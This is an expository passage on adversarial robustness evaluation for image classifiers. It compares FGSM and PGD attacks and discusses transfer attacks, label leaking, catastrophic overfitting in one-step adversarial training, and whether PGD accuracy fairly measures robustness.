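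Kurakin and colleagues also found a gap on ImageNet. They attacked four undefended networks at a budget of 16/255, using FGSM and the basic iterative method. FGSM produced error rates of 62% to 70%, while the iterative method produced 73% to 79%. The extra steps made a bigger difference under a stricter test, which counts an attack as successful only if the true class drops out of the network's five highest-ranked classes. By that count, FGSM succeeded on 40% to 55% of images and the iterative method on 70% to 76%.

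The choice of attack hardly changes the conclusion about an undefended network, because nobody would call it robust whether it kept 33% of its accuracy or 4%. The choice matters more for a model presented as a defence, because the claim is about the percentage itself. It matters most for networks trained on one-step examples, which can score very well under FGSM and fail completely under PGD.

FGSM can also distort comparisons between models, in either direction, because its errors don't cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from another. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy by 23.4 points under FGSM and by 42.3 under PGD-20, so FGSM understated the benefit of the defence by almost half. But FGSM overstated the wide network's lead over the original network when both were PGD-trained. The lead was 4.4 points under FGSM and only 2.1 under PGD-20.

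### Attacks computed on another network

An attacker without access to the target network's gradients can compute adversarial examples on a source network, and these may also fool the target. FGSM sometimes does better than PGD in such transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested transfer attacks from several source networks.

| Target | Source | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | Undefended copy | 95.2% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
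| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | PGD-trained copy | 87.3% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | Undefended copy | 87.3% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | PGD-trained copy | 98.8% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | Different architecture (B) | 98.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

Each copy has the target's architecture but started training from different random weights. The PGD columns use seven steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. When source and target had the same architecture and training, PGD examples transferred better than FGSM examples. The 0.0% accuracy in the first row is oddly lower than the 4.1% left by seven-step PGD using the wide network's own gradients, so the exact value warrants caution.

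FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD only when the source network differed from the target in training or architecture, and then by at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, examples from the undefended copy lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by less than two points with either attack. On MNIST, FGSM examples from architecture B left accuracy at 95.4%, slightly below the 95.6% left by FGSM with the target's own gradients. The target's gradient at the original image was such a poor guide to an effective perturbation that another network's gradient worked as well.

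FGSM's advantage looks larger in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. They took the images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and measured how many also fooled the target. This transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM and 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method. Some of the difference comes from how the images were selected. The iterative attack fools the source on more images, and the additional ones are probably harder to make any network misclassify, which lowers its transfer rate. Kurakin and colleagues also report the target's error over all the altered images. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different networks, FGSM's lead on that measure is under 5 points, compared with about 15 for the transfer rate.

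### Why fitting one network can cost transfer

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the source network's parameters. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, arguing that FGSM underfits because its linear approximation fails far from the original input, while the plain iterative attack reaches a poor local maximum of the source network's loss that other networks are unlikely to share.

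The two-pixel example from earlier can illustrate this. The source's loss was $d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 - d_1 d_2$, each pixel could change by at most 1, and a loss above 1 meant a misclassification. Suppose the target's loss is $d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$, without the product term. The two networks then have the same slopes at the original image and differ only in curvature.

| Attack on the source | Point reached | Source's loss | Target's loss |
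|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| PGD | (1, −1) | 1.8 | 0.8 |

PGD lowers the second pixel because the source's product term curves its loss. The target has no such term, so PGD's example fools the source but not the target. FGSM doesn't account for the curvature, so its example fools only the target. If the target had the same product term, PGD would be the stronger attack on both models, as it was between Mądry and colleagues' similarly trained copies.

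Dong and colleagues' remedy was to keep many steps but make each one depend on the gradients of earlier steps as well. Their attack replaces the current gradient with a running sum,

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla L(x^t)}{\|\nabla L(x^t)\|_1}$$

and moves each pixel by the sign of $m_{t+1}$. The number $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and dividing by the gradient's total absolute size stops one large gradient from dominating the sum. Plain FGSM transferred better than the plain iterative attack in 22 of the 24 source–target pairs that they tested on ImageNet. The version with momentum transferred better than FGSM in all 24, and it fooled the source networks about as often as the plain iterative attack did.

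*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with attacks computed on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, at 16/255. The plain iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and FGSM on only 49.2%, yet FGSM transferred better to all twelve other targets, fooling them 28.7% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for the iterative attack. Adding momentum raised the iterative attack's average to 33.1%. An extension that also averages gradients over several nearby points reached 50.9% and still fooled ResNet-50 every time, so an attack can transfer well without losing success on the source network.

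It is still unclear whether overfitting explains the iterative attack's weaker transfer. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) attribute it to running too few steps. Transfer experiments often set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if every step moves it the same way. If three steps out of ten go in the opposite direction, the pixel moves only $0.4\epsilon$, while FGSM would move it the full $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues found that larger perturbations tended to transfer better. With a fixed step size, adding steps improved transfer until the iterative attack overtook FGSM. They note that perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's perturbations are already as large as possible.

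Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, report an apparently opposite result. When they raised the number of steps from 2 to 20, the share of ResNet-50 examples that fooled a second network, Inception-v3, fell from 37.1% to 15.5%. The two findings may be compatible, because Tao and colleagues set the plain attack's step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so longer runs take shorter steps, while Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed. Tao and colleagues attribute part of the decline to signed steps overshooting a peak, and they report better transfer when each pixel's step size can only decrease.

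Evidence from outside ordinary image classification is mixed. In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM examples transferred better than PGD examples from a neural network to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. In face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) found that a different kind of iterative attack did not transfer less well when it ran for longer.

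FGSM is still not a better measure of robust accuracy than PGD. A transferred example is just another point in the ball, and on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks, accuracy under transfer attacks was at least 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.3% and 45.8% under PGD using the targets' own gradients. But the third premise needs a qualification, because PGD is the stronger attack when the attacker has white-box access. An attacker who must work from a different network may do better with FGSM or with an iterative attack designed to transfer.

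## Models that withstand FGSM but not PGD

FGSM accuracy exceeded PGD accuracy by at most 29 percentage points on the ordinarily trained and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues tested. For networks trained on one-step adversarial examples, the gap can be nearly 100 points.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and replaced half the images in every batch with adversarial versions. They drew a new budget of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at one fixed budget had become robust only at that budget. Their attack was a close relative of FGSM. Instead of moving away from the true class, it takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

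$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla L(x, y_{LL}))$$

An iterative version repeats the move in steps of one pixel level. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

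The iterative attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 3.0%, barely above the undefended network's, so robust accuracy is at most 3.0%. Accuracy under the one-step attack with the same target class was only 3.1 points below its clean value, which overstates robust accuracy by at least 71.5 points. Under the basic iterative method (the third attack in the table), which is PGD without the random start, the defended network did slightly worse than the undefended one.

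A different one-step attack would not have exposed the weakness. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one-step method raised accuracy against all the one-step methods they tried. Several one-step attacks can therefore all produce high accuracy figures that overstate a model's robustness.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, and it classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% under FGSM at a budget of 2/255, and 88.7% at 8/255. With 50,000 test images, this means the attack at 8/255 turned at least 6,050 wrong answers into right ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the clean accuracy of 76.6% is a tighter upper bound on it than the FGSM accuracy of 88.7%.

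They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Two-class logistic regression is the simplest case. If $w$ holds the model's weights, FGSM adds $\epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$ to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other, so anyone who knows $w$ can read the class off the perturbation. The linear model can't exploit this because the perturbation pushes its score the wrong way, but a deep network that trains on such images can learn to recognise the pattern.

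They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images for Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. That was too few to raise accuracy on adversarial examples above accuracy on clean images, which explains why nobody had noticed the effect earlier.

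The leak disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM and recommended other one-step methods, such as FGSM with the network's predicted label in place of the true one. These methods avoid the leak but can still greatly overestimate robustness. The attack towards the least likely class never uses the true label, yet a network whose robust accuracy was at most 3.0% kept 74.5% accuracy against it.

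Robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, yet in their figures the measured accuracy rose between 2/255 and 8/255, by 2.5 points under FGSM and by one point under the least-likely-class attack. Such a rise proves that the attack is missing adversarial examples, and an evaluator can detect it without a stronger attack for comparison.

### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained their original and widened CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples at 8/255, as part of an experiment on how network size affects robustness.

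| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |

FGSM accuracy overstated the robust accuracy of the FGSM-trained wide network by about 95 points. It also ranked that network above the PGD-trained and ordinarily trained wide networks. The FGSM-trained network actually had the lowest PGD accuracy of the three, below even the ordinarily trained network, which had no defence.

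The low training loss shows that the optimisation had worked. The networks fit the FGSM examples almost perfectly, and the larger one fit them better, without any gain under PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to label leaking, since FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples that a network can overfit to. Leaking accounts for the accuracy above the clean value, but the restricted set is probably the more important part of this explanation, because Kurakin and colleagues' network failed against iterative attacks even without label leaking.

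### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, measured PGD accuracy during FGSM training. They found that a network first becomes reasonably robust, but its PGD accuracy then drops to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on FGSM examples improves. They named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting.

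Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed one collapse batch by batch. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 13. They then resumed training from epoch 12 for four more epochs of 196 batches each. At each stage they tried FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length.

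| Batches | PGD accuracy | Effect of FGSM steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Network still robust | Longer steps fool it more often |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | All lengths lose effect and leave similar accuracy |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | The shortest steps fool it most often |

While PGD accuracy was falling, the smallest perturbation that could change the network's prediction shrank quickly. A new decision boundary then formed around the points where FGSM lands. After that, an image moved along the FGSM step was often classified correctly at the start, incorrectly about a fifth of the way along, and correctly again at the end. FGSM tests only the endpoint, so it misses the errors in between. At this budget, a fifth of the step changes each pixel by less than two levels out of 255.

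The network rarely recovers by itself, because FGSM now produces training images that the network already classifies correctly. The misclassified points closer to the original image never enter the training data.

### Proposed causes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to local non-linearity of the loss, because the gradients inside the ball became nearly perpendicular to one another in the same epoch that the FGSM and PGD losses separated. When the gradient varies that much, FGSM's step does not reliably reach high loss, so the network learns little from the resulting examples. They also added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the gradients aligned. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this penalty prevents the collapse in many cases where FGSM training fails, but that training with it takes two to three times as long as plain FGSM training.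 The penalty's success is good evidence that non-linearity is part of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the loss becomes non-linear so abruptly.

Other explanations focus on the fixed length of the FGSM step. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues suggest that it becomes robust only to changes of that size. In support, they found that PGD changed more pixels by amounts between zero and $\epsilon$ when attacking a collapsed network than when attacking a robust one.

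The collapse doesn't require a fixed step length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just past it, so the step length varies between images. With this attack, PGD accuracy fell more slowly, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65. No new boundary formed along the attack's direction, and the attack failed because its steps had become too short.

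The overall length of the perturbation alone doesn't determine whether FGSM training works either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that starting FGSM from a random point helps because it shortens the typical perturbation. But Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried the random start without clipping the result back to the ball, which makes the typical perturbation about 115% as long as plain FGSM's ($\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, if the step's direction is unrelated to the starting point). Their training worked at budgets up to 11/255, whereas plain FGSM training collapsed above 5/255 and the clipped version above 8/255.

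Golgooni and colleagues point instead to slopes close to zero. FGSM uses only the sign of a slope, so when the slope is near zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip a pixel's perturbation from $+\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. In their experiments, the network's weights made an unusually large jump in the epoch of the collapse, and the perturbations of the same images also changed sharply. Ignoring the smallest 35% of slopes in each image prevented both the jump and the collapse. But it also left those pixels at their random starting values, between the extremes, so its success is also consistent with Wong and colleagues' explanation.

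Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), links the onset of the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which are altered training images that fail to mislead the classifier. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which leads the attack to produce more of them. This feedback loop would explain why the collapse is sudden, and Lin reports that suppressing these examples can prevent it. In one experiment with perturbations of up to 16/255, FGSM training with a random start still collapsed in the ninth epoch.

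### FGSM as a training method

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work at a budget of 8/255 by starting from a random point in the ball. They took one FGSM step from that point and clipped the result to the budget. They then tested the trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
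| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

A step of 16/255 spans the whole width of the ball, so clipping puts nearly every pixel back at an extreme value, which removes the benefit of the random start. The collapse did not show in clean accuracy, which was 85% and 86% for the two collapsed networks, about the same as for the networks that remained robust.

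Wong and colleagues are generous to their method in describing it as just as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM-trained network matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure comes from a different architecture and a weaker test. Compared with PGD training that used the same techniques for speeding it up, FGSM training was nearly six times as fast, but its accuracy was 4.6 points lower. Golgooni and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10, with 45.10% for random-start FGSM training and 50.04% for ten-step PGD training.

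The remaining robustness is real. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1 and found 96.8% for the one trained with FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. They had trained both networks at a budget of 0.3, but the exact computation would have taken too long at that budget.

To catch training runs that did collapse, they ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of 128 training images after each epoch. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the earlier network. With so few images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is too imprecise to measure robustness but precise enough to detect a fall to zero. With this check, plain FGSM training produced a network with 38.86% PGD accuracy, although its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

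A training recipe that works on one dataset can fail on another. Golgooni and colleagues trained with a random start and a step of $1.25\epsilon$, the ratio that Wong and colleagues had found best. PGD accuracy was 45.10% on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. With a step of $\epsilon$, it was 23.78% on CIFAR-100. Results can also vary between runs of the same recipe. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with an older random-start method from ten random seeds, and PGD accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. Each network therefore needs to be tested with PGD, even if its training recipe has worked before.

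FGSM can be useful in training and still fail as a test. An attack that misses some adversarial examples during training may leave the network less robust than it could have been, but a stronger attack can reveal this afterwards. During testing, the evaluator wrongly counts every miss as robustness. Wong and colleagues also treat the two uses differently, training with one step and evaluating with 500 steps per image.

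### Whether a network can overfit to PGD

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting for any pair of attacks, a weaker one used in training and a stronger one used in testing. Under this definition, the weaker attack could be PGD. Running PGD for longer may not reveal that a model has overfitted to it, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of attack or from exact computation.

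So far, networks trained with multi-step PGD have shown small gaps in accuracy between attacks at the training budget, and no collapse. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes other kinds of attack, was only about six points lower than under seven-step PGD. Even a second step in training can make a large difference. Golgooni and colleagues trained networks with two-step PGD at 8/255, and their accuracy under a 50-step attack was 48.43% on CIFAR-10 and 26.72% on CIFAR-100. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterative perturbations are harder for a network to predict, but results on two datasets at one budget can't rule out a collapse in other settings.

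PGD training also has a well-known overfitting problem, but the network overfits to the training images rather than to the attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that, after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while raising it on attacked test images. Running PGD on the test images reveals this decline in robustness, so PGD accuracy remains informative.

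The closest case to overfitting to PGD in these experiments is Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. They trained it using PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, then tested it using PGD with a limit on the perturbation's overall length. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, which they interpreted in an early version of the paper as significant resistance to such attacks. They withdrew that interpretation in the later version. Perturbations of that size can change which digit a picture shows, and the network was much more brittle against an attack that used only its decisions, without gradients. They suspect that the first layer, which had learned to threshold pixel values, masked the gradients that PGD needs.

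## The claim that PGD stands for all gradient-based attacks

The fourth premise of the argument for PGD accuracy is that no practical attack leaves much lower accuracy than PGD. Comparing PGD with FGSM or any other single attack cannot establish this. Mądry and colleagues offered a more general reason to believe it, describing PGD as a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. Their case has five steps, some much better supported than others.

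| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PGD's loss soon stops rising, wherever the run starts | 20 runs around the same image, on both datasets | Observation |
| Runs around the same image end at similar losses | 100,000 runs on each of ten images | Observation |
| No other first-order attack finds much higher losses | Generalisation from those runs | Conjecture |
| A network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks | The conjecture, plus tests with a few other attacks | Inference |
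| First-order attacks are the ones that matter in practice | The popularity of first-order methods in machine learning | Stated belief |

### Many maxima of similar height

The attacker's problem looks very hard because a deep network's loss can have many local maxima in the ball, points where no small change raises the loss. A PGD run may end at a low maximum, as in the two-pixel example. Some earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable and settled for a linear approximation.

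Mądry and colleagues checked how much PGD's starting point affects the loss it reaches. They first followed 20 PGD runs from random points around the same image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses were fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10. They then took five test images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, on both an ordinarily trained network and a PGD-trained one. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. These losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

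The runs reached different maxima. Two endpoints were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For $n$ pixel values, that distance is about $\epsilon\sqrt{2n/3}$, or 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, where opposite corners of the ball are 3.5 apart. The angles between the maxima were close to 90°, as they would be for unrelated perturbations. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell and then rose again, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

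The runs reached many different local maxima, and none had an exceptionally high loss. Their similar loss values are more informative than if every run had reached the same point, which would have shown the loss at only one maximum. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM's linear approximation would have predicted that they lower the loss.

### From similar losses to a universal adversary

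Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, but expect first-order methods to have trouble finding them because their many restarts found none.

If they are right, a network that keeps its loss low under PGD also keeps it low under every other first-order attack. They tested this by attacking their PGD-trained networks with other methods. On CIFAR-10, using the Carlini–Wagner loss made PGD slightly weaker, leaving 46.8% accuracy instead of 45.8%. On MNIST, a high-confidence version of that loss, which pushes the wrong class ahead by a wide margin, left 93.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. Carlini–Wagner examples also transferred less well between copies of the CIFAR-10 network, leaving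 78.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for PGD examples.

These attacks are similar to PGD, differing mainly in the loss, the number and size of the steps, or the network that supplies the gradients. The accuracy totals also don't show how many images these attacks succeeded on where PGD had failed. The results therefore give weak support to the statement by Mądry and colleagues that resistance to PGD brings resistance to a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches".

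The last step rests on the observation that almost everyone in machine learning optimises with first-order methods, mainly variants of stochastic gradient descent. This is a good reason to expect strong attacks to use gradients, but attackers can use other methods. Mądry and colleagues treat attacks without gradient access as weaker because the attacker knows less. That holds for attackers who make the best possible use of what they know, but in practice an attack without gradients can do better than PGD, as happened on their own MNIST network when the perturbation's overall length was limited.

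### The analogy with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded adversary in cryptography. Given unlimited time, an attacker could break most ciphers by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore require security only against attackers whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length, such as its square or cube. Trying every key takes twice as long with each added bit, so it soon exceeds any such limit. A cipher can be secure in this sense even though an attack that breaks it exists in principle. Similarly, a network might count as secure even if adversarial examples exist, as long as no first-order method can find them. Mądry and colleagues limit the attacker's method rather than the computing time because nobody yet understands well how hard many machine-learning problems are.

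The cryptographic limit covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, including ones nobody has invented, while the first-order limit leaves out methods that may be just as fast, such as querying the network's decisions. Cryptographers can also often prove that any fast attack on a system would yield a fast solution to some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but decades of attempts have not produced a fast method. The counterpart for PGD would be a proof that PGD succeeds on an image whenever any first-order attack does. No such proof exists, and the statement is false for a single PGD run with fixed settings, as the one-pixel example showed.

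Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. They argue that if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the first is no more robust. A defence that merely slows PGD down may add only seconds, while a cipher's designer can make an attack take longer than the age of the universe.

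The analogy also changes what "robust" means. An adversarial example lowers robust accuracy even if nobody can find it, so even a guarantee against all first-order attacks would leave robust accuracy unknown.

### The reach of 100,000 restarts

If a share $p$ of starting points leads to a higher maximum, the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. With 100,000 runs, this chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about three in 100,000. So for the ten images tested, the experiment all but rules out a higher maximum reached from a larger share of starting points than that. Ordinary evaluations often use a single start, which gives much weaker evidence.

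In thousands of dimensions, however, a region can be wide in every direction and still fill almost none of the ball. Suppose that every starting point in a certain box leads to a higher maximum, and that the box covers 99% of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The box fills only $0.99^{3072}$ of the ball, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it. Mądry and colleagues therefore have good reason to allow for isolated maxima, although an attacker who relied on random starts would miss this box too.

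Ten images and a few networks are enough to show that concentration can happen, but not that it happens on most images or on networks with other defences.

All of these runs also used the same loss and update rule, so their agreement shows that the starting point matters little, but not what a different loss or rule would find. Even a loss that has stopped rising doesn't prove that a run has reached a maximum. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with a fixed step size for up to 1,000 steps on twelve adversarially robust networks. When PGD failed on an image, it often ended up alternating between the same two points on the boundary of the ball. Each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same cycle forever. The median failed run was repeating itself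 within 90 steps on eight of the networks, but was still reaching new points after 1,000 steps on two CIFAR-100 networks.

Changing the update rule has usually made little difference. Yang and colleagues' variant, which accumulates raw gradients, lowered accuracy by only 0.31 points more than PGD did. Doldo and colleagues write that attacks without the sign function often perform about as well as PGD once they run for enough steps. Athalye and colleagues also consider the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack, but they cite Mądry and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

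### Loss and misclassification

The conjecture is about how high the loss can get, but accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label is correct. Cross-entropy loss determines whether the label is correct only when the loss is low enough or high enough. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct answer. If the true class has a probability below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so a loss above $\ln K$ (about 2.30 for ten classes) guarantees an error.

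Between 0.69 and 2.30, the predicted label depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.3, which gives a loss of 1.20. The network is correct if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 equally, and wrong if one of them has 0.4. A better attack can therefore succeed without finding a higher maximum of cross-entropy, even at a point with a lower loss, as in Xia and colleagues' toy network.

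*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that replaces cross-entropy with losses that each target one wrong class. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network from 89.3% to 88.36% and of their CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 44.03%. MultiTargeted uses gradients, so it is a first-order attack, and it beat the original PGD results by less than two percentage points. A longer PGD run with cross-entropy might have produced part of that improvement. For these two networks, the claim that no other first-order attack does much better is fairly accurate.

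On other networks, the choice of loss matters more. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares PGD with cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and DLR, a logit difference that Croce and Hein rescaled so that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. It also tests PGD runs that switch from one loss to another partway through. These are the accuracies left on three robust networks:

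| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR | Cross-entropy and Carlini–Wagner | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.14% | 46.62% | 47.62% | 44.56% | 44.50% |
| CIFAR-100, network A | 31.82% | 29.20% | 29.25% | 28.68% | 28.68% |
| CIFAR-100, network B | 32.90% | 28.10% | 28.23% | 27.68% | 27.67% |

On network B, replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, although Mądry and colleagues had found that loss slightly weaker on their own networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, the three losses gave accuracies within a point of one another when used separately, but a run that used the first two lowered accuracy about two points further than the better of them did alone. Similar results from several losses therefore don't show that an attack has found the lowest possible accuracy. Every run started from the original image, so random restarts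 might have narrowed these gaps.

Doldo and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets. On four of five ImageNet networks, their PGD results were within one percentage point of those from RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. They were within three points on CIFAR-10, but only within seven on CIFAR-100.

None of this contradicts the conjecture in its narrowest form, which is about local maxima of the loss that PGD maximizes. But the fourth premise requires a broader claim about accuracy under attacks with any loss. The evidence supports only a weaker version of that claim, that accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy is often close to accuracy under the best known gradient-based attack, but is several percentage points higher on some networks.

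### Loss curves on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of a PGD run shows how robust a network is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained a small network design with two convolutional layers in three ways and measured accuracy under PGD-20 with three random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD accuracy at 0.1 | PGD accuracy at 0.2 |
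|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at a budget of 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at a budget of 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. As in the original experiments, the loss levelled off before the attack ended. The curves for the two PGD-trained networks were similar, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their PGD accuracy at 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. Durgule concludes that mean loss does not reliably separate robust networks from weak ones.

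The comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded those losses at 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. The 60-point gap shows only that loss curves at one budget can't predict accuracy at a larger one.

The averages do show, though, that a low average loss doesn't rule out misclassified images. Both averages are well below 0.69, and any single image with a loss below 0.69 is classified correctly. The accuracies in the table imply that PGD at 0.1 caused the first PGD-trained network to misclassify about 15% of the images it had classified correctly, and the second about 11%. Durgule found that the step at which each image first failed distinguished the networks more clearly. The study used one dataset and one small design, so it is weak evidence about larger networks.

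### Why researchers adopted PGD accuracy

PGD accuracy became the usual measure largely for practical reasons. Exact verification was infeasible for large networks, while anyone who could train a network could run PGD on it. Once the threat model fixes the perturbation budget, the evaluator only has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a number of starts. Short runs also find most of the adversarial examples that PGD can find. When PGD succeeded on the twelve networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, it typically needed two or three steps. But some images take thousands of steps, and a thorough test takes a lot of computation. Running up to 1,000 steps per image on a single ImageNet network took about 29 million gradient computations.

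PGD was also used for both training and testing, so the same code could produce a defence and score it. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in a public challenge. Attackers could then compare results on the same fixed networks. Gowal and colleagues did this with their MultiTargeted attack, which took first place on both leaderboards.

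A survey by Athalye and colleagues greatly strengthened the reputation of PGD training. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose white-box robustness was claimed but not mathematically proven. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, leaving five with 5% accuracy or less. Of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the other, also a form of adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that budget.

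Athalye and colleagues judged PGD training sound because their attacks, though sometimes successful, did not contradict its claims, and because its designers had already run the recommended checks for masking. However, they used PGD for perturbations of this type, not a new kind of attack, and the 47% accuracy they measured is slightly higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had already reported.

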